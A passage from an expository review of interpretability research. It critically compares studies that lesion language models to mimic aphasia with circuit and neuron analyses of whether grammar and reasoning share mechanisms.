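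Wang and colleagues used an ordinary transformer, OLMo, and a related model, OLMoE, in which each layer has 64 small MLPs called experts and a router that sends each token to eight of them. They trained one copy of each model on 313 samples of speech from people with Broca's aphasia and another on 63 samples from people with Wernicke's. During training, they multiplied each weight by its gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's error is to that weight, and added up the sizes of the products for each unit. The units with the highest totals had contributed most to learning aphasic speech. In the original models, they then replaced the weights of up to 2 per cent of the units with random values, starting with the highest-ranking units.

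The damaged models were tested on a text version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test that combines results for speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into a score out of 100. A score below 93.8 counts as aphasia, and the intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82. Damage to the selected units lowered the score more than random damage of the same size. In OLMoE, damage to the Wernicke units lowered it faster than damage to the Broca units. In OLMo, the two kinds of damage eventually led to similar scores.

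These scores show that the selected units were important, but a single quotient measures the severity of an impairment, not its kind. A patient who has lost comprehension and one who has lost naming could have the same quotient. As evidence that the kinds differ, Wang and colleagues give the damaged models' replies to one question, "How are you today?" OLMoE answered "Yes" after the Broca lesion, and OLMo answered "You are not an AI model" after the Wernicke lesion. They also trained a classifier to tell the two aphasias apart. Of the texts it judged, it assigned 80 to 95 per cent to the intended type, but those texts came from copies trained to imitate aphasic speech, not from the lesioned models.

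Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, compared individual symptoms of aphasia in damaged models and in people. In five models of about a billion parameters, they zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer at a time. Each damaged model answered 20 prompts, such as requests to describe a first job or repeat the word "catastrophe". They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to check the resulting 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms of aphasia. They applied the same checklist, also using Gemini, to 6,000 samples of human speech, 5,000 from people with five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without it.

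The distributions were very different. People had far more trouble with grammar and meaning, while the models mostly repeated themselves, produced stock phrases or wandered off the topic. A narrower comparison, between human narratives and the models' answers to open-ended prompts, also includes the models before damage. The numbers are the average percentages of texts with each symptom in the group:

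| Symptoms | Human narratives | Damaged models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Grammar | 17.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Fluency | 15.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Sounds or word forms | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Repetition, stock phrases, straying off the topic | 14.2 | 33.4 | 32.3 |

The last two columns are almost identical, so the table mainly compares people with the usual output of small language models and shows little about the effects of damage. Many of the lesions evidently had no effect. Roll and colleagues found that damage in roughly the last 30 per cent of the layers produced almost no symptoms. They also generated text by always taking the most probable next token, which encourages repetition. A fairer comparison would select lesions that impair a model about as much as a stroke impairs a patient, and subtract the symptoms the model already had.

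Roll and colleagues did find some resemblances to particular aphasias. They compared the symptom profile of each type of patient with that of each kind of lesion, and scored the similarity on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. The best match, at 0.81, was between anomic aphasia, in which people have trouble finding words, and damage to the part of attention that computes "keys". It was the only match that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But the same lesions scored 0.70 when compared with people who had no aphasia.

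The two studies do not really contradict each other. Wang and colleagues selected units that were likely to matter and measured how far a clinical score fell. Roll and colleagues went through the whole model and asked whether the symptoms occurred in the same proportions as in patients. A model that repeats one phrase endlessly would do badly on the Western Aphasia Battery, but its symptoms would not resemble Broca's aphasia. The claim of clinical alignment would be much stronger if the scores of Wang and colleagues' lesioned models on the separate parts of the battery differed in the same directions as those of patients with the two types of aphasia.

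### Attention, MLPs and depth

Roll and colleagues' data are more useful for comparing one lesion with another. Damage to MLPs made meaning unclear 2.7 percentage points more often than damage to attention did. Across all the symptoms, the two profiles differed by 3.7 points, or by 8.1 when the lesion removed the whole component. The difference is consistent but small. A classifier that used the symptoms to identify whether a lesion was in attention or an MLP was right only about 55 per cent of the time on unseen models, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

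The difference between damaging attention and damaging MLPs is also not a division by cognitive domain, since a model needs both components for grammar and for arithmetic. A computer likewise fails differently when its memory is faulty than when its processor is.

Damage at different depths caused different symptoms, which might be evidence that language models process language in stages. Omitted grammatical words and short, simplified sentences were most common after damage to the earliest layers, while false starts and malformed words were most common after damage about 60 per cent of the way through the layers. Roll and colleagues suggest, speculatively, that models deal with grammar and meaning early so that later layers can work on the wording. But damage to an early layer also disturbs every later layer, so the layer where damage causes a symptom may not be the one that normally performs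 the impaired task. The symptoms were also hard to score consistently. When another language model, Qwen, rescored 500 of the outputs, its agreement with Gemini's scores was 0.026 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Roll and colleagues also replaced weights with the average weight, to check whether their results depended on setting weights to zero. One version of this check gave similar results, but it was nearly the same lesion as zeroing. Weights are positive and negative in roughly equal measure, so their average was close to zero, and the replacement values were only about 0.2 per cent as large as the weights they replaced. A unit's average activity may be far from zero, so this check does not address the objection to zeroing activity.

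### An argument from a missing part

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) also damages a model, but its argument depends on a step the model never had. Gary Dell's theory of picture naming holds that a person first selects a word by its meaning and then assembles its sounds. LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text, can also name pictures, but it produces written tokens and has no step that assembles sounds. If people do have two separate stages, damaging LLaVA should reproduce the errors that arise in the first stage but not those that arise in the second.

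Yang and colleagues compared LLaVA with 88 people who had aphasia after a stroke. Both named the same 175 pictures. To damage the model, they multiplied some of the weights in one layer by random factors, so that a weight $w$ became

$$w' = w(1 + \varepsilon)$$

with $\varepsilon$ drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. They did this in each of the 40 layers with different amounts of noise and 50 sets of random numbers, for about 37 million attempts in all. For each type of answer, they then asked whether the pictures that most often produced it in patients also most often produced it in the model. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pictures came in the same order for both.

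| Answer to a picture of a cat | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Related in meaning ("dog") | 0.32 | 0.17 to 0.46 |
| Unrelated real word | 0.44 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Non-word that sounds similar | 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.47 |
| Real word that sounds similar ("mat") | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.26 |
| Non-word that sounds quite different | 0.08 | −0.06 to 0.23 |

Errors related in both meaning and sound, and failures to answer, also had correlations of about 0.4. In all, six of the eight types showed a reliable correlation. Dell's theory assigns the other two to the assembly of sounds.

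The design is ingenious because a stroke may only weaken the assembly of sounds, whereas nobody built that step into LLaVA. But the result fits the theory less neatly than Yang and colleagues suggest. Dell's theory also attributes similar-sounding non-words to the second stage, and these did show a correlation. Yang and colleagues had made no firm prediction about them, and explained afterwards that some pictures evoke a weak meaning, which makes any kind of failure more likely. That may be right, but it could also have explained a correlation for "mat".

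The intervals for "dog" and "mat" also overlap. One correlation is reliably above zero and the other is not, but this does not show that the first is reliably larger than the second. When Yang and colleagues analysed the 40 layers separately, the highest correlation for words like "mat" was 0.27. Chance may have inflated this figure because it is the highest of 40, but it is hard to reconcile with their statement that the correlation for these errors stays near zero at every depth. They propose a better test, adding a component trained on speech sounds to see whether the missing correlations appear.

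The argument is about stages in people. For a language model, the results are mainly a reason to be cautious about correlations with patients. Many of the same pictures were hard for both the patients and the model, perhaps because the objects are unfamiliar or have unusual names. But leaving aside failures to answer, the patients' most common error on a picture was never the model's.

### Whether damage only subtracts

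Caramazza assumed that intact minds have the same parts, and that damage removes parts without adding any or changing how the rest work. These assumptions were hard to check in patients. Researchers can check them directly in a model, where the assumption about damage often fails.

Roll and colleagues zeroed the attention "keys". An attention head sets the weight of each earlier token by multiplying a query from the current position by a key from the earlier one. If every key is zero, every product is zero, so the head gives all the tokens the same weight. With 100 tokens in the text, each gets 1 per cent. The head still adds to the stream, but it now adds an even blend of the whole text, which the later layers may never have received in training.

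A lesion can also change how the surviving parts work, because the model rescales the stream before each component reads it, dividing the stream by its overall size. Suppose one part of the model has written 3 to the first entry of a two-entry stream and another part has written 4 to the second. The size of the stream is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so the component reads 0.6 and 0.8. If a lesion removes the 4, the size falls to 3 and the component reads 1 and 0. The surviving signal has grown from 0.6 to 1, although the part that wrote it has not changed. This growth partly repairs the model if the signal favours the right answer, but makes the damage look worse than the loss of the removed part alone would if the signal favours a wrong one.

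Backup heads are another form of self-repair. To measure how much they contribute, an experimenter can ablate the head they compensate for and hold all later components at their values from the intact run. If the logit of the right answer falls by 4 with the later components held fixed, but by only 1 when they can respond, they have made up three-quarters of the loss.

Larger models may withstand damage better. Roll and colleagues found no symptoms after damaging any one of the layers they tried in a model with 7 billion parameters. But when they removed a quarter of the weights in one MLP component across several layers at once, the model repeated itself in 41 per cent of its answers. If a large model can still do a task after a single lesion, that is therefore especially weak evidence that the task doesn't depend on the damaged part.

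Damaging a unit that serves several functions can also create a false signal. Suppose that two units together represent whether a noun is plural and whether a number is large. The model reads plurality as 0.6 times the first unit plus 0.8 times the second, and largeness as 0.8 times the first minus 0.6 times the second. When the units are at 6 and 8, plurality is $3.6 + 6.4 = 10$ and largeness is $4.8 - 4.8 = 0$. Setting the first unit to zero weakens the plurality signal to 6.4, but it also changes largeness from 0 to −4.8. The model now has a false signal that some number is small, in a sentence that may contain no number.

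A lesion like this would impair both grammar and arithmetic because the two signals, though separate, use the same units. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that the tasks share a mechanism. The experimenter could remove plurality alone by subtracting its contribution from both units, 6 from the first and 8 from the second, which leaves largeness at 0. But this requires knowing beforehand which combination of units represents plurality.

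Lesioning copies of one model easily satisfies the assumption that all subjects have the same parts, but the conclusion then applies only to that model. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the units for their social lesions in the same way in each model, yet the lesions had quite different effects in different models.

### Models and patients as subjects

A patient and a damaged model are good subjects for different reasons:

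| | Patients | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Performance before the damage | Usually unknown | Measurable on the same questions |
| Place and amount of damage | Due to accident or illness | Chosen by the experimenter |
| Repetition | No two injuries are the same | The same lesion, or thousands of random ones |
| Time after the damage | Months in which the brain may reorganise | No relearning unless someone trains the model again |
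| Reversal | Incomplete recovery | Exact |
| Tests without language | Possible | Impossible if the model takes only text |

Researchers can compare a targeted lesion in a language model with a random lesion of the same size, an especially valuable control that hospital patients cannot provide. Roll and colleagues zeroed all the key weights in the first 13 layers of a model, and the average length of its answers fell from 27 words to 3. When they zeroed the same number of weights at random, the average stayed at about 27. The change therefore depended on the location of the damage, not just the amount.

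Repeating an experiment on one model can give a false sense of certainty, though. Yang and colleagues obtained almost the same correlation for correct answers with each of their 50 sets of random numbers, from 0.488 to 0.508, which shows that the particular noise hardly affected the result. But all the runs used the same LLaVA model, so they are not equivalent to 50 subjects, and another model might give a different answer every time. Exact repetition also requires good records. Roll and colleagues cannot guarantee an exact copy of some of their partial lesions, because they had not yet begun to record the random numbers that determined which weights to remove.

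Because the damage is reversible, researchers can test whether an activation is sufficient for a task as well as necessary. In Roll and colleagues' experiments, the program saved the original weights, damaged a copy, collected the model's answers and put the weights back. An experimenter can also restore only part of what the damage destroyed. Suppose a lesion makes a model fail on the problem about Weng's pay. The experimenter copies from the intact run only the activity that seems to represent 12 × (50/60), and leaves everything else damaged. If formulation and calculation are successive stages, this should restore the right answer when the lesion was in formulation, but not when it was in calculation.

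The closest equivalent with a patient is to write the expression on paper. That would test whether he can work out a written expression, but not whether he uses anything like it when he solves a word problem in his head.

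## Whether grammar and reasoning use the same circuits

A lesion can show that a task depends on some part of a model, but that part may be only a fraction of what the task uses. Circuit researchers try to find everything the task uses. A circuit is a small subgraph that nearly reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when researchers overwrite the rest of the model. If grammar and reasoning have separate faculties, the circuits for different grammar tasks should overlap heavily with one another and only slightly with the circuits for reasoning.

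### How to find a circuit

The nodes of the graph are usually attention heads and MLPs. Each is connected to all later ones through the residual stream. Even GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 connections. An experimenter can overwrite what one head sends to a particular MLP without changing what it sends elsewhere.

The search for a circuit begins with minimal pairs. For agreement between subject and verb, the clean input might be "The keys on the cabinet" and the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet". Let $M$ be the probability the model gives to plural verbs minus the probability it gives to singular ones. Activation patching can show how far $M$ falls when one connection carries its value from the corrupted run. Patching every connection separately would take far too long in a large model.

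Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed a way to estimate all the effects in a few runs, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). "Edge" is another word for a connection, and a gradient measures how much a result would change if some quantity changed slightly. The method takes the difference between what the sending component puts out in the two runs, and multiplies it by the sensitivity of $M$ to what the receiving component takes in. It averages this sensitivity over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. The score of the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

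$$s_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ in the clean and corrupted runs, $x$ and $x'$ are the two inputs as vectors, $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to the input of $v$, and $m$ is the number of blends, usually five.

The blends matter when a component is so active that small changes in its activity don't affect $M$. Suppose a connection carries a single number, 10 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and $M$ rises by one for each unit up to 5 and then stays level. Replacing 10 with 0 therefore lowers $M$ by 5. But the gradient at 10 is zero, so a method that used only the clean input would score this connection zero. Five evenly spaced blends give values of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average gradient is 0.4, so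 the score is $(0 - 10) \times 0.4 = -4$, close to the true effect of $-5$.

The experimenter then ranks the connections by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, because a connection that counts against the right answer is also part of how the model does the task. The circuit is the smallest set from the top of this ranking that preserves at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. To test a candidate, the experimenter runs the clean input with corrupted activity on every connection outside the candidate, and calculates its faithfulness:

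$$F = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the logit difference $M$ is 4 for the clean input and −4 for the corrupted one, a circuit that gives 2.8 has a faithfulness of (2.8 + 4)/8, or 0.85. Getting much closer to 1 would mean adding many connections that each have very little effect.

Like any patching, this method detects only connections that carry information differing between the two inputs. Both inputs are in English and mention a cabinet, so the circuit may leave out the connections that carry those facts, even if the task requires them.

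### Two ways to compare circuits

The overlap of two circuits (intersection over union) is the number of connections they share divided by the number in either:

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit for one task preserves the model's performance on another. To test task A's circuit on task B, the experimenter takes only the list of connections from A and runs the model on inputs from B. The listed connections carry activity from the clean B input, while the rest carry activity from a corrupted version of it.

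Overlap and faithfulness can disagree badly. Suppose the circuits for tasks A and B have 100 connections each and share 20, so their overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. If those 20 carry most of the information that matters for B, A's circuit may still have a faithfulness of 0.7 on B. Now suppose the circuits share 80 connections, for an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67. A's circuit will still have a faithfulness of zero on B if it lacks the only connection that carries information about the plural noun to the rest of the model.

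The overlap between two circuits also depends on their sizes. A circuit of 40 connections that lies wholly inside a circuit of 200 has an overlap of only 0.2 with it. The larger circuit will probably work for both tasks and the smaller one for only one. Hanna and colleagues found a case like this in GPT-2 small, where the tasks were to name the category a word belongs to, as in "diamonds, and other gems", and to name the country of a given capital. The two circuits had an overlap of 0.58 when counted by components. The larger circuit, for categories, preserved 61 per cent of the model's performance on capitals, but the circuit for capitals preserved only 20 per cent of its performance on categories.

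### Ten tasks in five models

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, used both measures to test the suggestion by Mahowald and colleagues that training might separate formal from functional competence. They studied models from five families (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2, Mistral and OLMo) with 2 to 8 billion parameters, about the largest that the method could then handle. They chose five tasks of each kind:

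| Formal tasks | Functional tasks |
|---|---|
| Agreement: "The keys on the cabinet", *are* | Recipients: Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives water to *Bob* |
| Pronouns: "The heroine went home because", *she* | Boxes: recalling which object is in which box |
| Using *never* where *ever* would be ungrammatical | Colours: recalling the colour of one of several objects |
| Categories: "Roses are a type of", *flower* | Years: a war that began in 1842 must end in a later year |
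| Plurals of invented words: one trult, two *trults* | Capitals: France, *Paris* |

They also included capitals in the reverse direction, from city to country. These were the medians across pairs of tasks:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

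The overlaps are small but well above chance, since two random circuits that each contained 2 per cent of a model's connections would have an overlap of about 0.01. For comparison, the circuits for the two directions of the capitals task, which are almost the same task, had an overlap of 0.43. The circuits for the tasks about recipients, boxes and colours, which all require keeping track of a situation, had an average overlap of 0.27.

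By this measure, grammar does not look like a single faculty. Its circuits share few connections with the functional circuits, but barely more with one another. Hanna and colleagues also grouped tasks with similar patterns of overlap. The tasks about agreement, *never* and invented plurals formed a group, but the next task to join them was the one about years. The task about categories joined the group of tasks about recipients, boxes and colours.

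Differences in circuit size may hide some of the sharing. The agreement circuit contained 0.71 per cent of a model's connections on average, and the colour circuit 3 per cent. Even if the whole agreement circuit lay inside the colour circuit, their overlap would be only 0.71/3, or about 0.24.

Cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well one task's circuit works for another task, gives more support to a separate faculty for grammar. Circuits worked better for other tasks of the same kind, formal or functional. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits worked for them, all five formal tasks were in the same group, while the two directions of the capitals task formed a separate one. This is compatible with a faculty for grammar, which requires functional tasks to differ from formal ones but not to all resemble each other.

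The separation was clearer when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components, or from single entries in the components' output vectors, instead of connections. But the medians in the table are low even between tasks of the same kind. A typical formal circuit preserved about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task. Grouping methods are based on relative similarity, so they can produce a clear group from tasks that share little.

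The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Three of the five functional tasks involve keeping track of a situation, and only the one about years tests formal reasoning. Hanna and colleagues left out social reasoning because models of this size were generally poor at it. Knowing that roses are flowers counts as formal rather than functional because it is part of knowing the word "rose", although it could as easily count as world knowledge.

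### Grammar inside reasoning

The functional circuits did not generally contain the formal ones, although one might expect them to, since a text-only model has to read a problem before it can solve it. Hanna and colleagues tested this by calculating what proportion of each circuit lay inside each of the others, because overlap would not reveal containment if the functional circuits were much larger. Most of the other circuits contained much of the small circuits for agreement and pronouns, but not much of those for categories or for *never*.

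This is weak evidence that the functional tasks do not use grammar. In the recipient task, the clean and corrupted inputs have the same grammar but a different name. If a model needs to parse the sentence to find the recipient, the parse will be much the same in both runs, so the connections that carry it can be left out of the circuit. A lesion to those connections could still ruin the model's performance.

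Hanna and colleagues also tried two tasks that involve no sentences: arithmetic in symbols, such as "25 + 3 =", and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal ones, nearly as much as the circuits for functional tasks in ordinary English. The small overlap between formal and functional circuits is therefore probably not only due to both kinds of task using sentences.

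### The MLP backbone

Every circuit included all the model's MLPs. The connections that all the circuits shared nearly always ran from one MLP to another, although the models have far more attention heads than MLPs. Hanna and colleagues call this shared part an MLP backbone. It ran through the whole depth of the models, which is evidence against it being a stage that prepares the input for separate faculties, since such a stage should be concentrated in the early layers.

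Leaving the backbone out of the comparison reduced the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. These results are hard to explain if the backbone contained only connections common to every circuit, because two circuits of equal size that shared at least half their connections would have an overlap of at least a third. Hanna and colleagues may have left out all the connections between MLPs, including many that appeared in only some of the circuits.

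Researchers disagree about what MLPs contribute to all these tasks. Some have proposed that MLPs store facts, others that they combine pieces of words in the early layers, and others that they do work specific to each task. Since an MLP contains thousands of neurons, two tasks could use the same MLP without using the same neurons. The backbone is therefore compatible with a single mechanism for grammar and reasoning, but it is not strong evidence for one.

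### Why faithfulness might be the better measure

Overlap gives every connection the same weight, but Hanna and colleagues argue that a good measure of similarity should also account for how much each connection matters to each task. Researchers could in principle compare the scores of all the connections directly, but EAP-IG is better at ranking connections than at estimating the size of their effects, and in pilot tests such comparisons made all the circuits look alike. Cross-task faithfulness accounts for importance indirectly, since a circuit that includes the connections most important to another task will preserve more of the performance on that task.

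They compare the measure to experiments in which people do two tasks at once and get worse at both, which suggests that the tasks compete for the same resources. The analogy is loose, because a circuit runs on only one task at a time. But their main argument is persuasive for high scores. If the circuit for agreement preserves most of a model's performance with pronouns, the two tasks very probably share important connections.

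A low cross-task faithfulness score is harder to interpret, because a single missing connection can stop a circuit from carrying information from input to output. Two tasks could share nine-tenths of their connections and still score zero. A score can also be too high if the circuit taken from the other task leaves out connections that work against the right answer.

The final version, *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (2026), published in *Computational Linguistics*, has a more confident conclusion. The earlier abstract said that shared mechanisms between formal tasks "may exist". The new one says the results suggest a shared set of such mechanisms, not all of them necessary for every formal task. That seems to describe the pattern correctly, but the low medians suggest that the shared set accounts for a small part of each task.

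### Calculating and spelling out

Arithmetic in symbols differs from grammar in two ways at once. "25 + 3 =" requires calculation, and it also contains digits instead of words. Separate circuits for the two might therefore reflect only the vocabulary. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, designed tasks that vary the vocabulary and the ability separately:

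| Task | Input | Answer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate in numerals | 2 * 1 + 3 | 5 | Yes |
| Calculate in words | two times one plus three | five | Yes |
| Spell out | 2 * 1 + 3 | two times one plus three | No |
| Write as a formula | two times one plus three | 2 * 1 + 3 | No |

If the input's vocabulary determines which circuit the model uses, calculating in numerals and spelling out the expression in words should use similar circuits, because the model reads the same expression in both tasks. But if the circuit depends on the ability, calculating in numerals should use a circuit similar to the one for calculating in words, even though those two tasks share no number symbols.

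Kisako and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with 500 pairs of inputs for each task. In their main analysis, each circuit consisted of the highest-scoring 2.5 per cent of connections, whether or not that was enough for the task. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, the two calculation circuits had a relatively high overlap with each other, and so did the two conversion circuits. Here are some of the faithfulness scores for Qwen3 8B:

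| Circuit found for | Calculate in numerals | Calculate in words | Spell out | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate in numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Calculate in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spell out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Write as a formula | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuit for calculating in words worked as well on calculations in numerals as the numeral circuit did. The circuit for writing a formula preserved almost all the model's performance at spelling one out, even though the inputs and answers of the two tasks are reversed. The circuit for calculating with the same numerals preserved only 40 per cent of that performance. Vocabulary alone therefore cannot explain which circuits resemble each other.

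The calculation circuits also preserved none of the model's performance on grammatical agreement. This was true even when the sums were written in words, so the lack of digits in the grammar task cannot explain the result.

The separation between calculating and spelling out is less clear in the other direction. The spelling circuit preserved 48 per cent of performance on sums in numerals, four-fifths as much as the calculation circuit, even though spelling out involves no calculation. Even the agreement circuit preserved 24 per cent.

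Part of the reason may be that a fixed circuit size suits some tasks better than others. With 2.5 per cent of the connections, the spelling circuit is nearly complete and probably includes some it doesn't need, while the calculation circuit falls well short of 85 per cent. Kisako and colleagues therefore also used the smallest circuits that reached 85 per cent. The spelling circuits then did much worse on other tasks, and the division between language and arithmetic became clearer. The researchers think the smaller circuits had lost connections that were not really part of spelling. That is plausible, but a smaller circuit generally preserves less of any task, so the clearer division does not by itself show that the lost connections were irrelevant to spelling.

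The control is also weaker than it looks because the main analysis scored only the first token of each answer. To spell out 13 − 4 + 9, the model had to produce only "thirteen", so it could ignore everything after the first number, whereas calculating the answer requires all three numbers and both operations. Kisako and colleagues later scored whole answers in Qwen3 8B and found broadly similar patterns for spelling, but they reused the circuits they had found from the first tokens.

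They also included word problems, which are closer to the problem about Weng's pay. In Qwen3 8B, the circuit for calculating in numerals preserved 80 per cent of performance on these problems, but the spelling circuit preserved 78 per cent, so the result does not show that the model reuses its calculation machinery once it has understood the story. The model also solved only 36.8 per cent of the problems. Because the stories in each pair differed only in their numbers, the circuit could leave out the connections used to work out which operation a story requires.

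### Parsing sentences and formulas

Brackets in arithmetic and phrases in sentences both group smaller units inside larger ones, and some experiments suggest that the structure of an arithmetic expression can influence how people process a sentence that follows. Varley's results from patients did not settle whether grammar and arithmetic share a mechanism for handling structure. Kisako and colleagues looked for such a mechanism in language models.

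One task was to name the part of a formula to calculate first, which in 6 + 2 * 5 is 2 * 5. The other was to find the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence, which is "students" in "many students study" and "study" in "students often study". Neither task's circuit worked well for the other task. In Qwen3 8B, the sentence circuit preserved 69 per cent of performance on sentences, while the formula circuit preserved 14 per cent. On formulas, the formula circuit preserved 57 per cent and the sentence circuit 18 per cent.

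The scores for formulas call for some caution because the circuits for agreement, pronouns and categories preserved 31 to 35 per cent, more than the sentence-parsing circuit did, even though those tasks don't involve the order of operations. Here too, the model had to give only the first number. When Kisako and colleagues scored the whole answer, these three circuits did worse, which suggests that the first number alone was a poor test of parsing.

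More surprisingly, the formula-parsing circuit preserved only 24 per cent of performance on sums in numerals, and the calculation circuit preserved 36 per cent of performance on parsing formulas. Someone who calculates 6 + 2 * 5 step by step has to decide which part to do first, so parsing should be a stage of the calculation. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may instead combine memorised results and rules of thumb. If so, these models may have no mechanism for arithmetical structure that grammar could share.

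Asking a model to name a phrase may also be a poor way to find out how it parses sentences, because the model may use grammatical structure differently when it continues a sentence than when it answers a question about one.

### Separate tasks without separate faculties

In the same model, the sentence-parsing circuit preserved none of the performance on agreement (−0.03), and the agreement circuit preserved 3 per cent of the performance on sentence parsing, although both are grammar tasks. If a score near zero showed that grammar and arithmetic belong to separate faculties, these scores would show the same for agreement and sentence parsing, and we could continue this reasoning until every task had its own faculty.

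Evidence for a faculty of grammar must therefore include extensive sharing among grammar tasks as well as low overlap between grammar and reasoning. Hanna and colleagues' overlap scores do not show such sharing, since two formal tasks typically scored 0.15, only slightly more than a formal and a functional one. Their faithfulness scores show a modest amount. Kisako and colleagues' results also show some sharing between agreement and pronouns in Qwen3 8B, where the agreement circuit preserved 48 per cent of performance on pronouns, but the pronoun circuit preserved 22 per cent of performance on agreement.

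Even within a single task, a circuit found for one version may not work for another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the wording, complexity or subject of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked for the other version about as well as that version's own circuit. In 86 pairs this was true in only one direction, and in 7 in neither. One task listed objects in boxes and asked what one box contained. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, though it would be implausible to attribute the two kinds of question to separate faculties.

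One circuit can contain two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition hardly worked on a task about objects in boxes, and vice versa. When they searched for a single circuit using a mixture of examples from both tasks, they found one with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Most of its connections came from one or the other of the separate circuits. A researcher who had labelled the mixture "reasoning" might have mistaken this circuit for a general reasoning mechanism.

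Some of the difference between circuits is also noise. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly resampled a task's examples and searched for the circuit again, and the circuits changed considerably. They also changed with the wording of the prompts and the settings of the search. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a modified scoring method is often more stable than EAP-IG, but also that different sentence templates for one task activate distinct circuits. An overlap of 0.15 between two grammar tasks would be easier to interpret if we knew the overlap between circuits found for the same task from different examples. If circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.3, then 0.15 between different tasks would be a lot.

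The search method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used both EAP-IG and relevance patching to find circuits for six tasks in five models. When they counted whole components, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

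They also ablated the circuits, and the results depended on whether the circuits were made of whole components or individual neurons. With circuits of attention heads and whole MLPs from EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With circuits of individual MLP neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. But only about 4 per cent of the neurons in a typical circuit for one example of a task belonged to the set that recurred in at least half the examples, compared with about 89 per cent for whole components. Most components therefore recurred across a task's examples but were also used in other tasks, whereas the task-specific neurons mostly changed from one example to the next.

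## Whether different kinds of reasoning use different neurons

Li and Subramani found that the neurons a task relies on mostly change from one example to the next. Some neurons may still matter across many examples, and Han and colleagues looked for these by summing each neuron's scores over all of a task's examples, usually about a thousand. Their results, from August 2026, are the strongest evidence so far that language models have something like separate faculties.

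### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Eight of the tasks test language, mostly grammar. Twenty test formal reasoning, which here means arithmetic, logic and predicting what a short computer program will print. Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether a rubber duck floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as how Wei feels after Ali praises him in front of the class. Han and colleagues gave the tasks to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The models did about equally well in all four domains.

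They scored MLP neurons with attribution patching, a simpler relative of the method that Hanna and colleagues used for connections. For each task they kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model, and measured how much these sets overlapped for each pair of tasks. They also disturbed the top neurons for one task while the model did another, and recorded how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost.

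| Domain | Overlap within the domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 12.9 | 3.0 | 25.9 | 2.5 |

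If two tasks have 1,000 top neurons each, an overlap of 12.9 per cent means they share about 229, and an overlap of 3.0 per cent means they share about 58. Chance alone would produce about one shared neuron. Tasks from the same domain therefore share many more top neurons than tasks from different domains, but even these usually share fewer than a quarter.

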